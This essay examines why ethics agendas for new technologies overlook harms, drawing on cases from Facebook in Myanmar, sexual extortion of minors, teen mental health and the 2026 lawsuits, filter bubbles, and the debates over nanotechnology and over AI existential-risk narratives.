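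United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough. Nobody has established how many people would have died without Facebook. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades and could have burned villages without it, and the investigators called for a thorough study of how far posts had led to violence. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry covers the subject in a single clause.

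The Task Force's agenda omitted this harm, but an American inquiry into child safety can't reasonably be blamed for that. Facebook is easier to blame, because the danger was already familiar from Rwanda, where broadcasters had incited genocide in 1994. In July 2014, a false rumour of rape that spread on Facebook set off a riot in Mandalay in which two people died. Local activists and researchers warned the company repeatedly, but Reuters later found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts. The alarm in Myanmar was loud enough, but the people raising it had no votes in America and little value to advertisers.

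### Sexual extortion

The attorneys general had feared that adults would sexually exploit minors through social networks. About thirteen years later, many adults were doing so, in a form that neither the attorneys general nor the Task Force had described. An offender poses as a girl of the victim's age, usually on Instagram or Snapchat, sends a sexual picture and asks for one in return. If the boy sends one, the offender threatens to forward it to the boy's friends and family unless he pays. Many of the offenders work in groups in West Africa and Southeast Asia. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of minors being financially extorted this way. They counted at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and linked the crime to at least 20 suicides.

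One of the boys who died was Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old from Michigan. Before his death in March 2022, two Nigerian brothers had extorted money from him through a hacked Instagram account. An American court sentenced each brother to seventeen and a half years in prison.

DeMay's case makes the Task Force's figures less reassuring. The researchers noted that most solicitors never tried to meet the minor, but an extortionist in Lagos has no wish to meet his victims. Most solicitors also seemed to be young, but a boy who believed he was talking to a 16-year-old girl might well report a peer, and DeMay's extortionists were in fact in their early twenties. The figures may have been right for their time, since this kind of extortion hardly existed then. As with ransomware, criminals needed an easy way to collect money from strangers, which payment apps and gift cards provided. Social networks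 gave them a way to threaten victims, because a victim's list of followers shows an offender whom to tell.

IDology's point about scale therefore deserved more attention than it got. But the attorneys general were not entirely right, because they had expected adults seeking sex rather than gangs seeking money. Age verification, their preferred remedy, might have stopped some adults from posing as teenagers when they opened accounts, but it would not by itself have stopped the brothers from using somebody else's account.

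### Adolescent mental health

The share of American high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, before falling slightly. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause. Many researchers who study the question think the evidence is much weaker than he suggests.

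Part of the dispute is about which groups and technologies to average together. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents in thousands of different ways, so that no single choice of method could determine the result. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this analysis mixed television with social media, and boys with girls. In the same surveys, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for girls' social media use. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation, though that would be a lot for one influence on something as complicated as a teenager's mood.

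Correlations also cannot show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) addressed this problem by studying Facebook's expansion from one American college to another between 2004 and 2006. They compared how students' mental health changed after Facebook reached their college with how it changed at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

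An effect of that size is small for the average person but can matter across a population. Suppose symptom scores follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers are above the threshold for depression. If every score rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about 11.6% would be above it. Among ten million teenagers, that is about 160,000 more. This is only an illustration, because the study covered college students using a much simpler Facebook, before Instagram or TikTok existed.

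Experiments that ask people to give up social media have not settled the matter. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that many of the experiments were too short, since someone who gives up a habit for a day may feel deprived. They said the longer experiments showed clearer benefits. They also argued that such experiments miss any harm to whole groups, because a girl who quits Instagram while her friends stay on it may become lonelier.

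In 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research it reviewed did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. The US Surgeon General had warned of a serious risk earlier that year, arguing in effect that companies should have to show their products are safe. The evidence seems to support a small average harm, probably larger for some girls, but not the claim that social media explains most of the rise in distress. Depending on its size, that harm could still affect more people than sexual extortion and predatory adults combined, but the Task Force's agenda omitted it.

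### The trials of 2026 and Australia's age limit

Officials took up teenagers' mental health in earnest once they had a company to blame for harming it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents, including a slide that said "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Blumenthal, by then a senator, chaired the hearing at which she testified. The documents made a diffuse effect of design look like something a company had known about and hidden, which prosecutors could pursue.

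In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, and Meta has to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The jurors decided that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is not a social media site. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

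A larger case followed in federal court in Oakland, where four states alleged that Meta had known its products could hook children and had lied about the danger (Ruwitch, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, 2026). Eight days after that report, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures, which ended the trial and settled the claims of 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October, Meta also settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi during jury selection for the second trial brought by individuals. Her claim against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went ahead, along with a 16-year-old girl's (MyNewsLA, *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026).

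These cases do not resolve the scientific dispute, because a jury decides whether a product harmed one person, who may be unusually vulnerable, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing. The size of the settlement does show how much the official agenda has changed. In 2008 nearly all states treated MySpace as a partner in keeping dangerous people away from children, but by 2026 states were treating the design of social media sites as the danger. The concern about predators remained, however. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from them (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

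Australia went further and revived the remedy that the Task Force had declined to endorse. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies can act on age when a law requires it, but it doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, since a child may have several accounts and can open new ones. The number also doesn't measure whether anyone became happier or safer, which will take longer to find out.

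### Filter bubbles and targeted advertising

Public alarm can also keep a concern on the agenda after the evidence for it has weakened. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who could choose all their own news would hear only opinions like theirs and become more extreme. The activist Eli Pariser added in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that algorithms would choose for them without their noticing.

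Researchers have since tested several parts of this argument. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among the oldest people, who used the internet and social media least. Around the 2020 election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the Facebook feeds of some 23,000 users for three months. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change. The median American user got about half of their content from like-minded sources, a large share but far from all of it. In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order and again found no significant change in polarisation.

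Meta collaborated on both experiments, and three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use. The content of a feed may also matter more than its one-sidedness. When Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political material people saw on X, formerly Twitter, those people's feelings toward the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The evidence weakens the claim that algorithms polarise people by isolating them, but it doesn't show that feeds are harmless. Vallor's current entry nevertheless calls the early worries about echo chambers "well-founded". Her evidence is the spread of conspiracy theories and political disinformation, which did real damage, but a false story can spread widely among people who also see many opposing views.

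Fear that targeted advertising was all-powerful peaked in 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The firm had boasted that it could tailor messages to voters' personalities. People again had an identifiable culprit, this time for an election result that had surprised many of them. The breach of privacy was real, but Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm had mostly used common methods and that some of the firm's own staff doubted its claims.

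Some evidence suggests that personality targeting helps sell products. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) matched cosmetics advertisements to users' extraversion, and people who saw a matching advertisement were about 50% more likely to buy. But the campaign produced only 390 purchases among roughly 3.1 million people, so the increase was from a tiny base. Political persuasion seems harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect on voters' choices in general elections. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump that targeted two million voters in 2020. They found no average effect on turnout, though the campaign may have slightly encouraged Biden supporters to vote and discouraged Trump supporters. Even that could matter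 in a very close election, but it is far less than the firm's clients and critics had believed.

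## Why foreseeable harms go unlisted: professional incentives and stock arguments

The attorneys general took up MySpace because voters were worried about it. Most computer science research attracts no such attention while it is under way, so listing its possible harms is largely up to the researchers. In any field, two selection effects can distort such lists. Professional incentives discourage people from looking for harms at all, and habits of argument steer those who do look toward harms they can measure.

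### Researchers who meant to think about it

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American research universities. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and the others in fields such as security, robotics and accessibility. All did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they described whether and how they considered the unintended consequences of their research, a term that covered foreseeable side effects as well as surprises.

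All 20 said considering these consequences was important, but none did so proactively. Most thought about them only when a form required it or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 recalled at least one unintended consequence of their own work. One had helped put a prototype language system online, where the public tried to break it with more than a million inputs, and then spent nights fixing it.

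The researchers gave several reasons for not addressing possible harms. Some assumed that research with good aims would do little harm, and others that nobody would bother to misuse a prototype. Several relied on their university's review board, although American rules require these boards to protect study participants and bar them from weighing a study's effects on society. One researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not anticipated this, though the funder's purpose made it fairly easy to foresee, and came to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

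Do and colleagues identify two main barriers to anticipating consequences, which are that researchers lacked a method for it and that universities rewarded them for publishing quickly. Students counted on their advisers to spot problems, while several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students. One doctoral student said that technical and theoretical hurdles came first and that unintended consequences were never among them.

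Pressure to publish may partly explain the lack of methods. Tools already existed, such as the Envisioning Cards, a deck that prompts designers to think about a product's wider effects, but none of the 20 interviewees reported using them. Do and colleagues say these tools suit product designers better than researchers and take a lot of time. But a better deck won't help much if researchers have no time to use the existing one. Some conferences had also begun to require a statement of each paper's broader impact. Interviewees called these statements superficial and pointed out that people write them after designing the study.

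The interviews show that these researchers did not look for harms, but they do not show that looking would have found any. One researcher said it was extremely difficult to predict what could go wrong without seeing a system in use. The sample of twenty people is also small, though people who agree to discuss this subject are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. One student's adviser had turned down a research idea at the start because of its possible bad uses, which is some evidence that looking can work.

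### Could the people affected have seen it coming?

In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, written for an American organisation of computing researchers called the Computing Community Consortium, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) argue that many harms are "willfully unforeseen". They say a thorough analysis would have revealed these harms, but nobody did one because companies reward employees for writing code and universities reward papers and grants. They also say that the affected communities can easily see many harms that the builders miss. Their examples of unforeseen harm include mortgage approval systems that increased inequality and hiring software that reproduced sexist and racist practices. But they offer no evidence that mortgage or job applicants foresaw these problems.

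Another of their examples, MS-DOS, allows a rough test. It was the operating system of the IBM PC in the early 1980s, when a computer typically had one user and no connection to other machines. When people later connected these computers to networks, the risks changed and MS-DOS was no longer suitable. Someone who bought a PC for bookkeeping in 1982 had little reason to imagine a stranger breaking into it from another country. The early warning that Bliss and colleagues quote came from a specialist, James P. Anderson, who wrote in a 1972 report for the US Air Force that there is no simple way to make a system secure later unless its designers build security in from the start.

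In this case, an expert in the relevant danger had a better chance of foreseeing the problem than the people it would affect. But Anderson stated only a general principle, nine years before the IBM PC existed. Bliss and colleagues, however, use MS-DOS to show how the use of a product can change, not to support their claim about communities.

The activists in Myanmar and the workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses described earlier could report problems because they were already living with the technology. The future victims of cryptocurrency scams could not have warned the Internet Activities Board in 1989, but an investigator of telephone fraud might have. People who use a technology or live with its effects seem best at noticing harms that have already begun on a small scale. Before a product is released, it may be more useful to ask someone who studies the relevant kind of harm, such as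 fraud or repetitive strain.

Anticipating harms requires someone who wants to look for them. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 federal report which found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. This should give companies a strong reason to look ahead, but the saving is only on repairs to their own software. When software leads to fraud or injury, customers and workers usually bear most of the cost.

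### The same arguments each time

People who do make time to discuss a new technology's ethics can draw on a large stock of old arguments. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, who studies technology and society, described this stock in 2007. They were asking whether nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, needed its own ethics, and found that most of the arguments about it were familiar from earlier technologies. The arguments also tended to come in pairs, because each one provokes a standard reply. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) summarise part of their analysis in *From Nano to Quantum*.

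| Type of argument | Example in favour of a technology | Standard reply |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Nanotechnology will cure diseases | Its particles may be toxic |
| Rights and duties | Parents should be free to enhance their children | Other parents would then have to do the same or see their children fall behind |
| Justice | The rich buy it first, but everyone gains in the end | The gap between rich and poor will widen |
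| The good life | Inventing things is part of human nature | People should not play God |
| Inevitability | If we don't build it, our competitors will | People decide what to fund, so they can decide differently |
| Precedent | Soot already contains tiny particles, so these are nothing new | Then we should worry about soot too |
| Moral change | People got used to IVF and will get used to this | Each acceptable step leads to a less acceptable one |

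Debates also often follow the same course. Promoters promise benefits, and critics answer with risks. Other critics then raise rights, fairness or the kind of life the technology encourages. Supporters reply that ideas about the good life are a private matter, and the discussion returns to consequences. A developer who agrees to study side effects then appears to have dealt with the criticism, and worries about habits and character drop off the agenda although nobody has shown they are wrong. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, estimated that 99% of public attention to nanotechnology went to toxic particles and environmental effects. That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and the 2007 analysis likewise gave examples of each argument without counting how often people used it.

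Stock arguments can make an agenda look more thorough than it is. The argument that new technology makes the rich richer applies equally to cars, computers and gene therapy, so it is too broad to count as a forecast about any of them. A committee could work through every row of the table for social media without noticing that a public list of followers helps an extortionist, because noticing it takes knowledge of the product and of how criminals work.

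On the other hand, people may repeat an argument because the problem recurs. The worry about unequal access to computers was old, and it turned out to be right. Shelley-Egan and De Jong argue that ethicists now writing about quantum technologies overemphasise novelty and could learn from the earlier debate over nanotechnology. But they warn against dismissing every new development as a repeat of the past. Their comparison shows that stock arguments alone do not set the agenda. Health and environmental risks were prominent in the early discussion of nanotechnology, whereas the discussion of quantum technologies has so far centred on economic and national competition.

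Ethicists used Swierstra and Rip's scheme to examine the debate on tissue engineering, which grows living tissue to repair or replace parts of the body. Experts dominated this debate. Arguments about consequences were by far the most common, and many papers also discussed principles, rights and duties. Arguments about justice or the good life appeared only occasionally. The ethicists found no discussion of how the technology might change people's moral views. They concluded that the experts had focused on measurable risks and benefits and paid too little attention to changes in experience, habits and perceptions.

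A larger review, *The Ethical Implications of Tissue Engineering for Regenerative Purposes* (2023), suggests that the gap persisted. It covers 237 articles published between 2008 and 2021. The reviewers found a substantial literature on how to run clinical trials responsibly, but listed "soft impacts on society" among the topics that still needed more attention. Neither study shows that these neglected effects have harmed anyone, so the studies are evidence that the agenda favored some topics over others, but not yet that it missed a harm.

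### Hard and soft impacts

Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder developed the distinction between hard and soft impacts in *Risk and Soft Impacts* (2012). Swierstra (2015) calls an impact hard when people can quantify it, nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful, and the technology directly causes it, as when a reactor explodes. Soft impacts are changes in habits, relationships, norms and ideas of a good life. They are hard to measure, people disagree about whether they are bad, and users help cause them. Plato's complaint that writing would weaken people's memories concerned a soft impact, as does the modern complaint that the internet makes people shallow.

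Institutions have practical reasons to prefer hard impacts. Officials can compare a numerical risk with a benefit and set a limit. In a liberal society, the state has clear authority to prevent harm but much less to tell people how to live. When a harm has a direct cause, a court or regulator can also hold a particular company responsible, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. Swierstra credits this system with making technology safer, healthier and more sustainable. Soft impacts don't fit the system, so they become "orphan impacts" that nobody is accountable for.

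Harms classed as "soft" can still be serious. *Recognizing the ethical implications of stem cell research* (Assen, Jongsma and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch trial of a stem cell treatment for damaged knee cartilage. The researchers had ethical approval, proper consent and safety measures, and the results were promising. But some patients set back their recovery by putting too much weight on the knee despite instructions, possibly because they overestimated how well the treatment worked. The cells had not injured them directly, so a list of the treatment's side effects would not have included this problem. In later studies, the researchers and physical therapists stressed the need for care.

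Many harms are hard in some respects and soft in others. For example, people may agree that playing violent computer games all day is harmful but disagree about whether to blame the game or the player. Soft impacts may also become hard over time, as Assen and colleagues note. The distress of teenage social media users has moved partly in that direction, since American states made it the basis of a legal claim while researchers were still arguing about the cause.

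The distinction helps explain some puzzling omissions. Online fraud seems an easy harm to list, since it is plainly harmful and measurable in dollars, but it fails the test of direct causation because a criminal comes between the technology and the loss. Swierstra mentions in a note that people do not usually count harm from misuse as a technological risk in the strict sense, though regulators may take responsibility for it. The same reasoning could apply to injuries in robotic warehouses, where the employer sets the pace. Agendas that concentrate on what a machine does by itself will tend to miss harms that depend on how people use it.

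### Is a disputed harm a harm?

A respectable reason for leaving soft impacts off an agenda is that reasonable people disagree about whether they are harms. The contraceptive pill is an example. In the 1950s, critics feared that contraception would undermine chastity and women's traditional place. They were right that sexual morality would change, but many people now regard that change as liberation. If a committee had listed "loss of chastity" as a danger in 1955, a researcher today could not say whether the harm had happened without choosing between the old sexual morality and the new one. Officials who refuse to make that choice for everyone may be respecting people's freedom.

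Swierstra accepts that people disagree about soft impacts, and makes that disagreement part of his definition. But he argues that they cannot settle these matters privately, because the effects are collective. Someone who dislikes what the internet has done to work or friendship can hardly opt out, since employers and friends have reorganised their lives around it. He therefore wants public discussion of soft impacts, based on realistic stories about how a practice such as nursing or raising children might change. Readers would compare their present values with those that might develop, without assuming that either set is correct. He thinks people should usually renegotiate the rules for a technology as they go along, as parents do with an adolescent, rather than choose between banning and permitting it.

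This is a good argument for discussing soft impacts, but it is less helpful for deciding which ones deserve money and attention. Writers can make almost any change sound plausible in a story, although Swierstra wants them to check their stories against evidence about the technology and human psychology. Part of the problem is easier than he suggests, because people can agree that a change will happen while disagreeing about whether it is good. Critics and defenders of the pill could both have predicted that more people would have sex before marriage. Ethicists can record a prediction like that in an agenda, along with the moral disagreement, and a later researcher can at least check whether the change occurred.

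## Whether attention to speculative risks crowds out present ones: the dispute over nanotechnology

Philosophers who worked on nanotechnology argued openly about which of its problems deserved their time. Some complained that their colleagues were writing about immortality and mind-reading while ignoring devices that doctors were already using. If they were right, speculation damages an ethics agenda twice, by adding exciting concerns and by displacing duller ones. This argument assumes that ethicists really favoured the speculative concerns, and that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another.

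### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the way ethicists come to treat speculative risks as expected ones. An ethicist begins with a possibility: if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's thoughts. A few lines later, the ethicist treats the connection as something on its way and asks how the law should protect mental privacy. The ethicist has given no evidence for the "if", but the "then" now seems to require action. Nordmann argued that because "ethical concern is a scarce resource", time spent on the "then" is taken from problems that already exist.

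Nordmann's starkest example concerns ageing. If people could stop ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. Once that possibility is taken for granted, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed becomes an accomplice to murder. Nordmann quotes a longevity researcher, Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. But Nordmann does not name anyone who accused doubters of complicity in murder.

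Nordmann thought writers had several ways of getting rid of the "if", one of which was to extend a trend. According to the minutes of a workshop on brain implants, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes included the suggestion that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that there was no trend to extend, because spelling out words by concentrating was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

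Nordmann also objected to reversing the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence was "making a big assumption", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal time because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. He was right that uncertainty does not make two outcomes equally likely, but an uncertain outcome is not necessarily negligible, and few people today would call human-level AI by 2050 too remote for ethicists to discuss.

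Nordmann accepted thought experiments as long as nobody mistook them for forecasts. For practical ethics, he wanted people to start from research that was already funded and ask whether the promised results were credible. He contrasted nanotechnology with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, and where nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

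In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) also offered an explanation of why so many ethicists speculated. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009, the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers. Research programmes wanted ethical work to build trust and anticipate objections. The boldest promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for it, since seriously debating a machine makes it seem likely. Ethicists had met this demand with what Nordmann and Rip called "an over-supply of speculative ethics".

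Nordmann and Rip named two present issues that ethicists had mostly overlooked. Deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, can also alter a patient's mood and even personality. Remote monitoring was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip did not count how many papers covered each subject, so their claim that ethicists wrote too much about speculative ones is an informed impression. It is still plausible, because philosophers can write about mind-reading without waiting for a laboratory to produce anything.

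### When an unlikely outcome deserves attention

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had already replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that keeping ethicists away from speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought people should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether it concerns the present or a remote possibility. In her view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is severe enough.

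Suppose one danger is certain to kill 100 people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths from the second is 1,000, ten times as many, which appears to favour Roache's position. But the choice between them also depends on how much the work would achieve. A year's work that halved the first danger would save 50 lives, while a year's work that reduced the probability of the second by one per cent of its present value would save 10 lives in expectation.

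Nordmann and Rip made much the same point when they accused their opponents of forgetting opportunity costs. The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. That may be true of the first paper on self-replicating machines but is much less likely to be true of the fiftieth. Roache's principle and Nordmann's complaint are therefore compatible, and the two writers disagree mainly about particular cases. The figures needed to settle those cases are hard to find.

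Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on what scientists promised. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) argued that this misdiagnosed the problem. They wrote that a promise about technology usually contains three claims: that the device will work, that people will use it, and that it will meet a need. For example, the developers of a chip for testing sperm at home expected it to work reliably, expected men to prefer it to a clinic, and assumed that couples would benefit. Lucivero and colleagues agreed that claims about feasibility are often too futuristic. But they found claims about desirability too conservative, because promoters assume that people's values will stay the same after the technology arrives. They thought ethicists need more imagination when they assess desirability.

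Some experimental evidence supports the idea that imagination helps. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people to list possible harms of medical AI and sorted the answers into 17 types. Among people who had no story, almost 80% of the answers concerned health, loss of services or privacy. People who discussed a speculative story gave much more varied answers. By a standard measure of diversity, their answers were equivalent to an even spread over 13 types, compared with five for the group without a story. The experiment measured variety rather than accuracy, so it cannot show that the extra harms were worth listing. But many of them, such as violence aided by technology, were not futuristic, so a speculative story can apparently remind people of ordinary dangers.

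### What became of the concerns

The most famous speculative concern came from Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised the word "nanotechnology". He imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and kept copying themselves, they might turn the world into "grey goo". King, Whitaker and Jones recount in *Speculative Ethics* (2011) that Drexler later accepted that manufacturing at this scale does not need self-replicating machines, so governments could simply prohibit them. He said he wanted to "clean up the mess" because the old fear was interfering with research. Forty years after his book, nobody has built such a machine, and there is no sign that precautions prevented anyone from doing so.

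Human enhancement has a more mixed record. No technology has extended life indefinitely or given healthy people the new mental powers that ethicists debated. But the workshop's forecast about brain implants looks more accurate than Nordmann expected. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated through implanted electrodes at 62 words a minute. This came three years later than forecast and was less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, but it was much faster than five letters a minute.

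In 2025 another Stanford team decoded sentences that patients only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The system could sometimes pick up words that patients had not meant to share, so the team tested a password that patients would think of to switch it on. Mental privacy had become a practical design problem, though only in a system tested with a handful of volunteers. No serious invasion of mental privacy is known to have occurred, and the advance owed more to machine learning than to nanotechnology. Still, a philosopher who worried about this in 2007 had a reasonable concern, if an early one.

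The mundane concern was that tiny particles might be poisonous. They can behave differently from larger particles of the same material because they have more surface for their weight and can reach places in the body that larger ones cannot. Nordmann gave this as an example of an issue that required no speculation. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation like that from asbestos. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic, but had too little evidence to classify the others. European Union experts could not rule out that titanium dioxide, a white food colouring that contains some nanoparticles, damages DNA. The EU banned it from food in 2022, but British officials saw no reason to do the same.

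Confirmed injuries to people are rare. In 2009 Chinese doctors blamed nanoparticles for lung disease in seven factory workers, two of whom died, but other scientists pointed out that the workers had also breathed fumes in a badly ventilated room. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so it is too early to rule out similar harm from nanoparticles. So far, neither the speculative concerns nor this mundane one has led to any known large-scale harm. Nordmann may have been right about which deserved more attention, but there is not yet enough evidence to prove it.

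### Why unclear risks stay on the list

Particles are also easier to study than self-replicating machines, because toxicologists can test particles on mice, while the machines do not exist. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, argues that this difference influences what people worry about. He is writing about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, but his reasoning applies more widely.

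He suggests that when people first hear of such a risk, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of being real. If they could then understand it fully, there would be a 90% chance of their becoming less worried. But they can fully understand only some risks, so they will drop many of the ones that are easy to analyse and keep nearly all of the hard ones.

Imagine ten risks, each of which starts at 10%. Nine are harmless and one is real, though nobody knows this. Five are easy to study and five are impossible to study. If the real danger is among the five easy ones, researchers confirm it and clear the other four. If it is among the five hard ones, they clear all the easy ones. Either way, the five hard ones stay on the list at 10% each, and at least four of them are harmless. At the beginning easy and hard risks were equally worrying, but by the end the hard ones make up all or nearly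 all of the list. (The 10% would change if people knew that exactly one of the ten was real, but in practice they don't.)

This is a selection effect, since a risk can be hard to study without being serious. But Garfinkel stresses that the remaining worry can be rational. A risk that still has a 10% chance of being real deserves more concern than one that researchers have ruled out. People who act on this worry should expect their efforts to "look a bit misguided after the fact", because most of the risks they worked on will turn out to be harmless. An agenda full of concerns that never materialised is therefore weak evidence that the people who set it reasoned badly.

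The argument depends heavily on the starting probability. If people should have started by giving each risk a 0.1% chance, the five that are hard to analyse would remain at 0.1% and might not be worth much effort. Garfinkel admits that it is unclear how anyone should choose the starting probability, and that evidence cannot change estimates much when a risk is hard to analyse. Studying a risk also does not always make it safe to dismiss. Bostrom has pointed out that when scientists calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, the chance of a serious mistake in their calculation may be much greater than the chance they calculated.

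Nanotechnology fits the argument only in part. Grey goo was hard to test, but Drexler and others largely dismissed it by reasoning about how a factory would work. Particle toxicity was much easier to test and has stayed on the agenda because some tests found a problem.

### Is concern a fixed stock?

Nordmann's complaint also depends on concern being limited. Psychologists call a similar idea the "finite pool of worry", meaning that when people become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. Some studies found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, as this idea predicts. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test.

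Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four questions, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families, the average fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But people talked about climate change less, with the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" falling by more than half.

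Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that in the United States, Italy and China, as people became more concerned about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. One of the researchers was Elke Weber, the psychologist who had done most to develop the idea of a finite pool of worry.

A severe threat may even make people more anxious about other threats. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom it had affected least. A single survey cannot show that the war caused the difference, because anxious people may give higher answers to both questions.

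The closest test of Nordmann's complaint concerns AI, where some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its benefits or about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a control group read nothing. Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they generally considered more likely.

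One result did suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the same comparison showed an increase of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the second experiment was probably a fluke, but five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. People who rate each danger separately can also rate all of them highly, whereas a funder with one grant to award has to choose between them.

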